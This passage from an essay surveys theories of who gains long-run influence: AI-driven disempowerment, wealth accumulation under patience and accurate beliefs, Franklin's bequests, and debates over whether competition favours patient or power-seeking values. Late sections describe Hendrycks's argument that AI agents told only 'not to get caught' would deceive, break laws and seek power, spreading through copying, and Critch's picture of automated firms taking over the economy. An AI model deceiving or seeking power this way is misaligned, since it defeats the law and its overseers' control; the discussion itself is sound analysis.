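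Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The government of such a state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without needing anything from most people. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and advise them on which to pass.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind, which it says all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress is uneven, people may keep essential jobs long enough to write rules that protect their income and their votes. Oil states also differ a lot. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one while putting much of the revenue into a public fund. Pensioners also fit the argument poorly. They do little paid work and hardly any fighting, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily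 on them because they vote.

Both examples differ somewhat from the situation Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. Most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, and pensioners can rely on younger people who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If a government tried to abolish pensions and elections together, it would have to send human police against the crowds, and some of the officers would have parents in those crowds.

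## Patience, accurate beliefs and the accumulation of wealth

A family that wants more influence in a hundred years can spend less than it earns and invest the rest, without having to win over officers or voters. Money is easy to convert into other kinds of influence, so whoever ends up owning most of the capital should have a say in many fields. Economists have been asking who that will be for about a century. They usually answer that it will be people who are patient and who predict the future accurately. The mathematics behind this answer is sound, but most of it assumes that owners live forever and that nobody steals from them.

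### Survival without a plan

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could make predictions without assuming that managers know enough to maximise profits. He was replying to critics of economics who objected that managers rarely do. Firms that make losses disappear, leaving the profitable ones, whatever their managers were thinking. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. If only one road has petrol stations, an economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving, even though none of them chose that road for its petrol.

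Milton Friedman's 1953 version of the argument is the best known, and Blume and Easley (2008) quote it at length in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. Friedman argued that a business that happens to behave as if it were maximising its returns will prosper and expand, and one that doesn't will shrink unless somebody keeps putting money in. This is a stronger claim than Alchian's. Alchian thought a firm only had to make some profit, which it can do by being better than its actual rivals, even if it doesn't maximise its returns.

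Alchian also warned against treating long survival as proof of skill. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand. Similarly, if a great many people start out with fortunes, a few of those fortunes may last a century by luck alone.

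Maximising profit can even make failure more likely. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximises the expected discounted value of its dividends will almost surely fail eventually, while firms that follow some other rules have a chance of surviving forever. A firm that has paid its cash to shareholders can't use it to cover losses in a bad year.

A gambler faces a similar problem when betting on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, if a correct bet returns twice the stake. Staking everything on heads at every toss gives him the highest possible expected wealth, but only about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.6¹⁰) of having any money left after ten tosses. If he stakes a fifth of his money on heads each time, it grows by about 2 per cent a toss in the long run. An actor who wants influence in the distant future should therefore care more about steady growth than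 about the highest average return.

### Two households over a thousand years

Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if some families were more patient than others, society would eventually divide into two classes, with the patient families having everything they could want and the rest living at subsistence level. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this, in which the most patient household ends up owning all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

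The reason is that each household has an interest rate at which it is content to keep its wealth steady. If β is its discount factor and r the interest rate, this happens when

β(1 + r) = 1

The rate is about 1.01 per cent for a household with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 2.04 per cent for one with a factor of 0.98. As long as capital earns more than 1.01 per cent, the more patient household keeps saving, and the extra capital pushes the return down. Once the return settles at 1.01 per cent, the less patient household no longer finds saving worthwhile and gradually spends what it has.

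Becker assumed that households live forever, to represent families that care about their descendants as much as about themselves. He also assumed that their patience never changes, that they face no risk, and that they cannot borrow against future wages. The ban on borrowing protects impatient households, because they always keep their wages.

In a complete market they lose even that protection. A market is complete if people can trade claims on every future event that affects them, including their own later earnings. If a household in such a market has logarithmic utility, so that each 1 per cent rise in consumption is worth the same to it however rich it is, its consumption c follows the rule

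c(t + 1) / c(t) = β(1 + r)

Both households face the same interest rate, so it cancels out when we compare them. The patient household's consumption grows relative to the other's by a factor of 0.99/0.98, or about 1 per cent, each period. Over 1,000 periods, this ratio grows some 25,000-fold. But if a period is a year and the two start out equal, the patient household consumes only 2.8 times as much after a century, so most of the divergence happens long after the original savers have died.

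### The cost of being wrong

People who save a lot can still lose their money by betting on things that don't happen. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, combined patience and accuracy in one theory. For a complete market whose total income stays within fixed limits, they showed that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. In the simplest case, where every period has the same odds, each household has a survival index

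s = log β − I

Here I is the error in its beliefs, which they measured by relative entropy:

I = Σ p(k) log(p(k) / q(k))

The sum runs over every event k that could happen in a period, p(k) is the event's true probability, and q(k) is the probability the household gives it. The error is zero if the household's beliefs are exactly right. Any household whose index is below the highest eventually has almost nothing.

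Suppose half of all years are wet and half dry, and two equally patient households each invest 100 in tickets that pay out in one kind of year. One knows the true odds and puts 50 on each. The other thinks 60 per cent of years are wet, so it puts 60 on wet and 40 on dry. The price of a ticket that pays 1 is the share of the total money placed on that kind of year, which is 0.55 for wet and 0.45 for dry. In a wet year, the accurate household gets 50/0.55, or about 91, and the other gets about 109. In a dry year, the accurate household gets about 111 and the other about 89. If both reinvest everything in the same proportions, the accurate household is about 4 per cent richer than the other after one wet year and one dry year.

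By the formula, believing a probability is 60 per cent when it is really 50 is an error of about 0.02, which is enough to outweigh the patient household's advantage in the earlier example. With this error and a discount factor of 0.99, the patient household's index is −0.030. The less patient household has accurate beliefs and a discount factor of 0.98, so its index is −0.020. The patient household's consumption relative to the other household's therefore typically halves about every 70 periods.

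| Periods | Patient household's share if both are accurate | Its share if its belief error is 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 73% | 27% |
| 500 | 99.4% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.005% |

The last column shows a typical history, and luck can push actual results above or below it for a while. The patient household would still come out ahead if it made a smaller mistake and put the chance of a wet year at 55 per cent. At 57 per cent, the two households would be about level. Investors often disagree about the prospects of a company or a country by far more than seven percentage points, so patience alone looks like a poor guarantee of lasting wealth.

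Neither part of the index depends on what a household wants the money for. A family that saves so that its descendants can cast bells forever does as well as an equally patient and accurate family that saves to control the government. The theory therefore only partly supports the claim that people who seek influence gain a growing share of it, because caring about the future is what helps a household gain wealth, and people can care about the future without wanting power. Paul Christiano has made the broader claim that people who care about the far future will gain influence over it because they save more.

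### When the better forecaster loses

In the example with wet and dry years, the household with accurate beliefs profits by betting against the other's mistake. For many real mistakes, no such bet is available. If a man wrongly believes that his restaurant will make him rich, his neighbours usually cannot profit from knowing better.

Blume and Easley constructed a case in which a trader with false beliefs accumulates more wealth than an equally patient trader with accurate ones, because he saves more. Both can buy only one asset, which doubles in value each period. One trader knows this, and the other always thinks the asset will triple. With the preferences that Blume and Easley gave them, the accurate trader saves a quarter of his wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths, so the optimist's wealth grows by half each period relative to the accurate trader's. If they start with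 equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2 per cent of their joint wealth after ten periods.

Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived. It depends on preferences that make people save more when they expect a higher return. With logarithmic utility, expected returns don't affect how much people save, and with some other preferences the optimist would save less. But the example shows that an actor in an incomplete market can gain a larger share of wealth through a false belief, provided the belief makes him save more.

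Unlimited growth also weakens the result, because how much people dislike an uneven life then matters too. If ρ is the rate at which a household discounts the future and θ is how strongly it prefers to keep its consumption level over time, its consumption grows each year by

(r − ρ) / θ

Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent. A patient household with ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 2 increases its consumption by 2 per cent a year. A less patient household, with ρ at 2 per cent and θ at 1, increases its consumption by 3 per cent a year and eventually becomes the richer of the two. The patient household expects to be rich later and, because it dislikes large differences in consumption over time, spends some of that wealth early.

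Population growth may let less patient people keep some capital as well. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin add a stream of newcomers who arrive with no wealth. In some cases the most patient people still own everything, but in others the less patient also hold capital. The newcomers need equipment to work with, and this demand can presumably keep returns high enough to make saving worthwhile for more people.

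### Ten blocks and a tax record

*Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) tested whether patient people are richer. The researchers invited 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who lived in Copenhagen at age seven, and 3,620 of them completed an online experiment. Each participant was due ten blocks of money in eight weeks and could delay any of them to sixteen weeks in return for 5 to 25 per cent interest. The researchers ranked participants by how many blocks they delayed, then looked up their wealth in Danish government records.

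The most patient third ranked about 6 to 7 percentiles higher in the wealth distribution than the least patient third, and the gap was about the same in every year from 2001 to 2015. The difference was about 215,000 kroner (roughly $33,000), or half the median person's wealth. Patience predicted a person's wealth rank about as well as education did, and about half as well as their parents' wealth did.

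Patient people might be richer because they study longer or earn more, rather than because they save. Epper and colleagues therefore controlled for 70 other variables, including income, school grades and parental wealth, and about three-quarters of the association between patience and wealth remained. Among people with hardly any savings, patience made no clear difference, which would be expected if the impatient people in that group had already borrowed as much as they could.

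Wealth might also make people patient, since someone with savings can easily wait eight weeks for a little more money. To check this, the researchers used an earlier survey of 2,548 Danes who had answered a question about patience at ages 18 to 21. Those who had been more patient were also richer about thirty years later. This is fairly good evidence that the patience came first, although a young person's patience may itself reflect a comfortable childhood.

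The results fit the theory quite well for its first century, when the patient household's lead is still small, but they provide little evidence about the later centuries. Only 13 per cent of the people invited took part, and their choices implied average discount rates of around 40 or 50 per cent a year. Anyone who applied such a rate to the rest of their life would hardly save for retirement, so the experiment is better at ranking people by patience than at measuring how patient they are. And since parental wealth was twice as good a predictor as patience, many people's positions probably depend more on their family's existing wealth than on their own patience. Rich families may also earn higher returns than poor ones, which would let an early lead grow without any extra patience.

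### Franklin's loans to young tradesmen

Benjamin Franklin tried something much closer to the theory's time scale. In 1785 the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour published a satire about a man who leaves small sums to grow at compound interest for up to five hundred years. Franklin wrote to thank him for the idea. In 1789, the year before he died, Franklin amended his will to leave £1,000 each to Boston, where he was born, and Philadelphia, where he had made his career.

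The cities were to lend the money at 5 per cent to married craftsmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city was then to spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century. By then the fund would have grown to about £4 million, which the city and its state would share.

In practice, compound interest produced less than Franklin had projected. Factories replaced many workshops, so fewer young men served apprenticeships, and those who did often couldn't find two people to guarantee a loan. Some borrowers never repaid. Boston's managers put much of the money into a life insurance company, and by the early 1890s their fund held about $391,000, perhaps two-thirds of the projected amount. Philadelphia's fund held far less. Some of Franklin's descendants went to court to claim the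 Philadelphia money for themselves and lost.

In 1990, when the two centuries were over, Boston had nearly $5 million and Philadelphia a little over $2 million. Each £1,000 had been worth about $4,400 in 1790, and prices had risen roughly fifteenfold since then. Boston's fund could buy about 75 times as much as Franklin's original gift, even though the city had taken out most of the money halfway through. The two funds began with the same sum and the same instructions, so most of the difference must come from how people managed them. A difference of half a percentage point in annual return is enough to produce a gap that size over two centuries.

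Franklin's bequests were a modest success as a way to influence the future. He had suggested that Philadelphia use its first payment to pipe in water from a nearby creek, but the city had built waterworks by 1801. Boston used its payment to found a technical school, which still exists, and Philadelphia later decided to spend its final share on scholarships for people learning trades. The school and scholarships were close to what he wanted, but they affected only a few thousand people, and no powerful group had reason to contest them.

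### Saving in order to give

The economist Philip Trammell has argued that some philanthropists should be far more patient than they are. Most investors prefer benefits now to benefits later, which keeps interest rates above what a perfectly patient person would require. A donor who cares as much about people in a hundred years as about people today can therefore profit from other investors' impatience.

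Suppose a fund earns 5 per cent a year after inflation and the cost of saving a life rises by 3 per cent a year. After a century, each dollar invested at the start can save almost seven times as many lives as it could have then. Even so, if the good done each year rises with the logarithm of spending, the best policy is to spend some of the fund every year, at a rate roughly equal to the donor's discount rate plus any yearly risk of losing the fund. A donor who discounts at 0.1 per cent and sees a 0.5 per cent risk would spend 0.6 per cent a year. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, which leaves little room for growth.

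Trammell's *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (2021) adds a strategic reason to wait. If a patient donor and an impatient one support the same cause, giving by the patient donor today may lead the impatient one to give less. The patient donor can often do better by letting the other spend first and saving for the years when the cause would otherwise have no funding.

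But the benefits of giving can compound too. A child who survives malaria may grow up to earn a living, pay for her own children's schooling and invent something. If spending on health or research yields more than 5 per cent a year in benefits of this kind, a patient donor should spend now, for the same reason that Trammell gives for waiting. The case for waiting also weakens as more donors accept it, because Becker's reasoning applies to them as well, and a large enough supply of patient money would lower returns until waiting was no longer worthwhile.

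### How fortunes come to an end

An annual risk of losing everything has much the same effect as impatience. If the household with a discount factor of 0.99 also runs a 1 per cent risk each year of losing its whole fortune, its effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, the same as its rival's. Its chance of keeping its fortune for a thousand years is about one in 23,000, which almost exactly cancels the 25,000-fold gain. Accumulation over centuries therefore depends on keeping such risks well below 1 per cent a year.

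Taxes, like ruin, can wipe out a patient household's lead. A tax that takes the same share from both households doesn't change the ratio of their wealth, but most inheritance taxes exempt small estates. Over thirty years the patient household gains about 36 per cent on the other, so a 40 per cent tax on its estate alone would leave it with about 0.8 times the other's wealth.

A fund that openly aims to grow for centuries may also alarm people who can take it away. In medieval England, rich people endowed chantries, where priests would pray for the donors' souls for ever. In 1547 the government of Edward VI declared the practice superstitious and took the property. The banker Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to accumulate for descendants not yet born. Some people calculated that the fund might absorb much of the nation's wealth, and in 1800 Parliament limited how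 long anyone could let income accumulate. The law didn't apply to Thellusson's will, but his relatives fought over it in court until 1859, and by then legal costs and poor management had consumed most of the expected gain.

Some endowments have avoided all this, such as those of several Oxford colleges that date from the thirteenth century. The colleges had living members who wanted the money to last and could make themselves useful to each new government.

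Even a fortune that survives may end up serving aims other than its founder's. Henry Ford's grandson, Henry Ford II, resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that it showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had paid for it. If each generation of trustees had an 80 per cent chance of keeping to the founder's aims, the chance that ten generations in a row would do so would be about 11 per cent. Founders can write strict rules to prevent this, but such rules can become hard to follow. Within a few decades, the trustees bound by Franklin's strict rules were struggling to find enough apprentices to lend to.

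## Whether competition favours some values over others

In a 2013 argument about which values will still have influence in the distant future, Paul Christiano said he thought competition would in time favour patience. He disagreed with the many people who expect endless competition to wear away kindness and leave only selfishness and skill at manipulation. The problem of succession plays a large part in his argument. A founder, for example, can't copy himself to run his foundation, so he has to leave it to people who want somewhat different things.

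### Why patience might win

His argument starts with survival and resources, which are useful for almost any goal. Suppose a woman wants to fill the universe with happy people, and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she spent everything on happiness now, he would expand unchecked, so she should expand too, or join others in stopping him, and spend her share on happiness later. The two would behave much alike for a long time, so neither would have an advantage.

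History hasn't looked much like this, and Christiano offered two reasons. One is that animals don't plan backwards from a distant goal. Rabbits act on drives such as hunger and lust, and those whose drives led them to breed left more offspring. People plan further ahead, but seldom very far, and organisations aren't much better. A company that pursues growth for its own sake grows easily, while a monastery that bought land to support its prayers might, after a century, put managing the land ahead of prayer.

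The other reason is that people pass on their values unreliably. Children take on only some of what their parents care about. A foundation can grow only by hiring from the people available, and its values gradually become theirs. Selection won't spread a trait that parents can't reliably pass on, however useful it is, and careful long-range planning is probably such a trait.

Actors that could plan far ahead and choose their successors' values would remove both causes. Christiano mainly had intelligent machines in mind, though he thought some future organisations might also be able to do this. Among such actors, success would not depend on what they ultimately wanted, as long as they wanted it for later. Patient investors would gain wealth, as Becker's theorem predicts. People who care about the future might have more children, and might use their political influence to shape the constitution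 instead of next year's budget. So Christiano expected the most influential values in a thousand years to be those of people who care today about what happens then. He thought this was one of the more reliable predictions about an uncertain future, though he allowed that something might block selection indefinitely.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi traces the idea to Carl Shulman, who had made a similar argument a year earlier. Christiano added a hopeful prediction that once people's short-term self-interest had lost its influence, the remaining values would resemble the moral views people profess. He guessed that, by his own standards, a mixture of everyone's long-term values would be perhaps ten times worse than his own, but probably not a thousand times worse.

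### Bells now or bells later

If Christiano is right, an odd or narrow aim is not in itself a handicap, as long as its holder pursues general resources first. Someone who wants the world to be full of bells in the year 3000, and who buys ironworks and shipping lines until then, does as well as someone who wants a world empire in that year.

Selection would still work against values that people have to act on soon or not at all. A woman who loves casting bells with her own hands falls behind competitors by doing it today, but she can't easily avoid this, because a promise that her successors will cast bells in a thousand years would matter little to her. Someone who wants to save a dying language can't wait either.

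The loss can be slow. Suppose two groups each start with 100 units of wealth and earn 3 per cent a year. The Savers reinvest everything, and the Casters spend 1 per cent of their wealth each year on bells.

| Years | Casters' share of the total | Casters' wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 100 | 27% | About 700 |
| 200 | 12% | About 5,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | About 1.7 million |

Whether the Casters have lost depends on what they need. After five centuries they can afford about 17,000 times as many bells as at the start, if the price of bells hasn't changed. But if they have to compete for something scarce, such as land or seats in a parliament, the Savers can outbid them by about 150 to one.

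The Casters could protect themselves by spending a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion. Spending 1 a year for ever would cost 1/0.03, or about 33, at the start. This would leave them in the same position as savers who began with 67, so their share would fall to 40 per cent and stay there. Even if their spending grew by 1 per cent a year, it would cost only 50, and they would keep a third of the total.

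The Casters would also be safe if the contest ended. If, after a century, both groups divided the scarce things by treaty or property became very easy to defend, the Casters could keep their 27 per cent. The bells might also pay for themselves, if the workshop attracted enough new supporters to bring in an extra 1 per cent a year. The Savers might even agree to a rule that everyone must spend 1 per cent, since they presumably want to enjoy their money at some point.

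### Patient fanatics

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, finds three claims in Christiano's argument. People who care about the distant future will have more than their share of influence over it, their values are mostly good, and a future shaped by such people will therefore be good. Crawford doubts all three, and uses an equation from evolutionary game theory to explore the first two:

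dx(i)/dt = x(i) × (f(i) − f̄)

Here x(i) is group i's share of the population, f(i) is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate across the population. A group's share grows when it spreads faster than average. If people with good long-term values start at 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, against 1 for everyone else, they make up about 60 per cent after ten units of time, where a unit could be a year or a decade.

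We can add some fanatics, who care just as much about the future but want, say, a religious or racial empire. They start at only 0.2 per cent of the population but spread at a rate of 1.8. The people with good values rise to just over 20 per cent and then decline. At that peak, the fanatics already make up about half the population.

It seems unlikely that any fanatical movement would spread that fast for ever. Fanatics tend to do well in frightening times, when a simple message and a loyal group are attractive, and badly in peaceful ones. Crawford also models ten fanatical groups that take turns, so that at each step one spreads at a rate of 2 and the others at 0.8. The people with good values start at 5 per cent of the population and spread at a constant 1.5. Some fanatical group outpaces them at every step, but by the time each has had its turn, the people with good values make up more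 than 90 per cent of the population.

Nobody knows which of these cases resembles the future, and Crawford concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. Influence also depends on more than the number of followers. Fanatics may seize power ruthlessly with a small following, and more reasonable people may gain influence because they judge the facts better and can compromise.

The fanatics count against Christiano's hope about what patient people want. They don't refute the claim that patience wins, because a fanatic who works for an empire three centuries away is very patient. Christiano admitted that his impression of forward-looking people came mostly from academics and intellectuals, who are a poor sample of patient people.

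Crawford objects to the first claim because people who care about the distant future may be too careful to shape it. They know that a drastic act could do enormous harm, that they can't foresee its effects, and that they might later change their minds about what is good. People with short-term aims hesitate less, and their actions can still have lasting effects. Crawford's example is President Trump's decision to take the United States out of the Paris climate agreement.

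But this is influence without steering, like the Federal Reserve's effect on other countries, whereas Christiano's claim was about whose wishes the future will reflect. The objection still has some force, because people who wait until they are sure may find that hastier people have already closed off their best options. Crawford adds that even if patient people with good values prevailed, they might build AI systems that turn out to have different goals, or they might act on values they would have rejected after more thought.

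### Wanting power for its own sake

The Savers might accept a rule that everyone must spend something, but an actor that wants only to grow would not. Christiano discussed such actors with Andrew Critch, another AI researcher. Critch had described a future in which automated companies gradually take over the economy and run it for the sake of production, even though each company does roughly what its owners ask. Christiano asked why people who value power for itself would beat people who want humanity to flourish but invest to gain influence in the meantime. He didn't think spending on flourishing could explain it, because a group could give everyone now alive a quickly rising standard of living for a small part of its initial wealth, much as the Casters can keep a third of the total while buying more bells every year.

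Critch answered that people with good aims would end up helping the power-seekers. Anyone who wants influence will often find it easiest to invest in or imitate the organisations that are best at gaining it. A church that wants money for the poor may buy shares in a company that pursues only growth. As such organisations multiply, their common aim may help them to cooperate while their owners are still quarrelling about whose culture should prevail.

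Christiano wasn't persuaded. Imitation could explain how a lead grows, but he wanted to know why the power-seekers had one in the first place. He also doubted that they would cooperate. If the United States and China both made widgets, an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese firms would earn less than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate the firm that gave them away. Critch replied that highly automated firms could negotiate faster, and might agree on lower prices when both gained. The two left the question open.

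Christiano seems right that people who love power for its own sake have no advantage over equally able people who want it as a means. Critch's worry makes more sense as a problem of supervision. A church that owns shares in a company can check its dividends every quarter, but it can't easily tell whether the company is lobbying against help for the poor. Owners who judge managers by measurable results will promote people who are good at producing those results, and some of those people will want power for themselves.

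Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" holds that actors with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources, and need differ from them only in how they finally use the resources. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) looked for values that would break this assumption. His main example is a "locust-like" actor, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose that burning up a whole galaxy gets a traveller to the next one 1 per cent sooner. Anyone who wants to use the galaxy, even for making paperclips, would refuse to burn it, so the locust, which would burn it, would reach the next one first.

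Two rivals who both want to use the galaxies can agree to travel slowly, since racing would waste what they both want. An arms race is similar, because both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money on something else. Carlsmith distinguishes these cases, which coordination could in principle solve, from a contest with a "locust", a rival that enjoys the race and so has no reason to stop.

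Carlsmith conceded to a questioner that his test was a little unfair, because he could choose the rival from every possible value system. Almost any set of values may have some possible rival that would beat it, but perhaps nobody will ever create that rival. It is also unclear whether burning a galaxy would help anyone travel faster. On Earth, even people who love growth usually want to keep what they have gained, so others can often bargain with them.

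### Heirs who may want something else

Christiano's planners could choose what their successors would value. If that is difficult or takes many resources, competition may favour actors that don't try. An actor that cares what its heirs want has to choose them slowly, monitor them, and sometimes go without them. An actor that accepts any powerful heir avoids this work. The careful actor can't overcome this disadvantage by copying its rival now and returning to its own values later, because by then it might no longer hold them.

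People already face smaller versions of this choice. Some give to charity while young because they fear they will care less when older, and some believers avoid books that might weaken their faith. Both groups may give up money or knowledge that would have made them more influential. Countries that founded distant colonies often lost control of them, but some of these colonies became very powerful and kept the parent country's language and laws.

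Suppose two families each have 100 members. The careful family grows by 2 per cent a generation, and in each generation 99.9 per cent of those who hold its values pass them on. The careless family grows by 3 per cent, but only 98 per cent pass on its values. If nobody who loses the values returns to them, the result after 100 generations is:

| Family | Descendants | Descendants with the founders' values |
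| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | About 720 | About 660 |
| Careless | About 1,920 | About 250 |

The careless founders have done worse if they wanted a particular thing, such as bells, and better if they only wanted many descendants. Their carelessness may not last, because some of the nearly 1,700 descendants with other values may care a great deal about what their own children believe.

How much a family benefits from keeping its heirs loyal probably depends on how much is still unclaimed. When there is free land or an entirely new technology, fast expansion can bring in so much that a few disloyal heirs hardly matter. Haste brings a careless family less if everything already has an owner, because one family can then gain only what another loses. This trade-off between speed and loyalty would favour some middle degree of loyalty, and values would go on changing.

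Machines could keep their values by copying themselves exactly, as ordinary software does. This works for an actor that doesn't need to change to stay competitive. But if its rivals keep building cleverer successors, it has to do the same, and it can't be sure in advance what values a cleverer successor will have.

### Rules about means

Values about how to behave are harder to postpone than values about what to achieve. A company that wants to build concert halls can wait a century to do it, but one that values honesty has to be honest now, and may lose a contract each time it refuses to lie. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition will wear away such values in AI systems. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as there is variation, competition and some way for the successful types to spread. Companies that copy one another's AI systems would provide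 all three.

Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and it is unlikely to be caught. Other companies see its results and copy it. Hendrycks expects agents that deceive people and seek power to spread in this way, even if nobody wanted them and the agents have no selfish intentions. Male lions similarly kill other males' cubs without intending to spread their own genes, and this causes about a quarter of cub deaths. The change could be very fast, because a new generation of software might take minutes instead of decades. Hendrycks thinks a few developers building kinder systems wouldn't stop this spread, because others would build less kind ones that did better.

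However, an extra option can hurt an agent if other people know about it. A customer who learns that an agent breaks the law whenever it can get away with it may hire a law-abiding one instead, and a court may fine the agent's owner. Hendrycks himself recommends stricter constraints on AI systems and institutions that reward cooperation. Both would work partly by making the looser rule less profitable.

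Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, is more optimistic and argues that competition produced kindness and honesty. People who help one another and punish cheats can usually beat people who fight alone. Harsh competition also doesn't have to leave a single winner. A great many species of plankton coexist, even though they compete fiercely in a largely uniform ocean. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, much as weaker states may join forces against a strong one.

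These cooperative values need certain conditions, such as roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory of who cheated. Suppose two traders each gain 3 a round by dealing honestly. A trader who cheats gets 5 once and only 1 a round afterwards, because his partner no longer trusts him. If his discount factor is β, honesty pays at least as well when

3 / (1 − β) ≥ 5 + β / (1 − β)

This simplifies to β ≥ 0.5, so patience can favour honesty as well as saving. But however patient someone is, he gains by cheating if he will never meet his partner again or is too strong to fear retaliation. Millidge allows that AI systems might not meet the conditions, for instance if one became much more powerful than the others, though a system stronger than any single rival could still be much weaker than all of them combined.

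Competition can reward honesty in some markets and dishonesty in others. A village baker who sells bad bread soon loses his customers, while a man who sells fake medicine online can change his name and keep selling. The effect of competition on honesty among AI systems will probably depend on which of these situations theirs resembles. People can still influence that by keeping records of what the systems do and holding their owners responsible.

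### Futures that nobody picked

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were worse fed and more diseased, and most people would probably have refused the change if humanity had been given the choice.

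Copying a rival's strategy can change the people who copy it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to postpone acting on their values for several generations. A band of foragers, for example, could have tried Christiano's strategy by farming until they were strong enough to keep their land and then returning to hunting. But their grandchildren would have grown up as farmers, and there would soon have been too many of them to live by hunting.

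Competition seems less strict today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than coal or gas, which Assadi thinks makes them less competitive, yet they haven't been conquered as a result. He gives two reasons why competition may become stricter again. If growth eventually reaches a limit and populations keep rising, people may have little to spare for anything except survival. Technology also now changes too quickly for selection to spread the practices best suited to any one stage of it, but selection would have enough time if technology stopped changing.

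He thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted, actors could coordinate without one, or defence could become so much easier than attack that people could safely ignore their rivals. Much the same things would protect the Casters, on a far smaller scale.

Coordination has worked in small places. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along each day, and the fishers checked on one another without any outside authority. States find coordination harder because cheating can be very difficult to detect. In 2015 a programming contest asked for software that looked like an honest tool for inspecting nuclear warheads but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program let an object with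 very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

Strong defence has protected at least a few ways of life. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, never had to compete with farmers, because for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them.

If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these protections, its probability is at least

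P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the earlier protections are missing. Someone who puts the three at 60, 70 and 80 per cent should give an evolutionary future at least a 34 per cent chance, leaving aside the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. To get below 5 per cent, one would need figures like 30, 40 and 40. Assadi's point is that it takes a good deal of confidence about the distant future to dismiss the possibility. The assumption of certainty is doing much of the work, though. If Millidge is right that competition can produce values people would welcome, a future without any of the three protections might still be one that many of us would have chosen.

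The protections also have dangers. A world government strong enough to forbid locust-like actors could forbid much else, and its subjects would have no foreign country to flee to or compare it with. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some limits on competition anyway, but he finds the prospect frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none of them could overthrow him. A world government would also have to last, and even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time for which the Earth can still support life.

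## When early advantages last

Someone who gains a powerful position affects the long run only if the position, or something they did with it, lasts. Social scientists who think early gains often last usually speak of "path dependence", meaning that later outcomes depend on early events that could have gone otherwise. They use the term for at least three things. Chance may decide an outcome, as a coin toss decides which football team kicks off. An advantage may reinforce itself, as when a port attracts merchants, who attract shipbuilders, who attract more merchants. Or an outcome may be hard to reverse. A government that floods a valley behind a dam can't easily restore the valley, even if engineers chose the site carefully and chance played no part.

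Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, complains that writers on politics seldom make clear which sense of "path dependence" they mean. In the loosest sense, it means only that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of nearly everything. Pierson uses the term only for processes in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely.

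### A lead of 21 buyers

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur showed how luck and reinforcement can combine. He imagined two new technologies, A and B, that both improve as more people adopt them. Buyers arrive in random order, and half naturally prefer A while half prefer B.

Let n(A) and n(B) be the numbers of people who have already bought each technology. To a buyer who naturally prefers A, say that A is worth 10 + 0.1n(A) and B is worth 8 + 0.1n(B). He buys B anyway if

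n(B) − n(A) > 20

The other type of buyer has the same preferences with the two technologies swapped. While neither technology leads by more than 20, all buyers follow their own taste, and the lead goes up and down like a count of heads minus tails. Eventually one technology gets 21 ahead, after 441 buyers on average, and from then on everyone buys it. Which technology wins depends entirely on the order in which buyers happened to arrive.

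A government that prefers the loser needs to act quickly. A subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 per purchase will win back the loser's natural customers when the lead has just reached 21, but the subsidy has to be more than 10 when the lead is 120.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all buyers are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with each sale, while technology B starts at 8 but gains 3 with each sale. Everyone buys A. But if the first two buyers had chosen B, the third would have got 14 from it instead of the 12 he gets from A.

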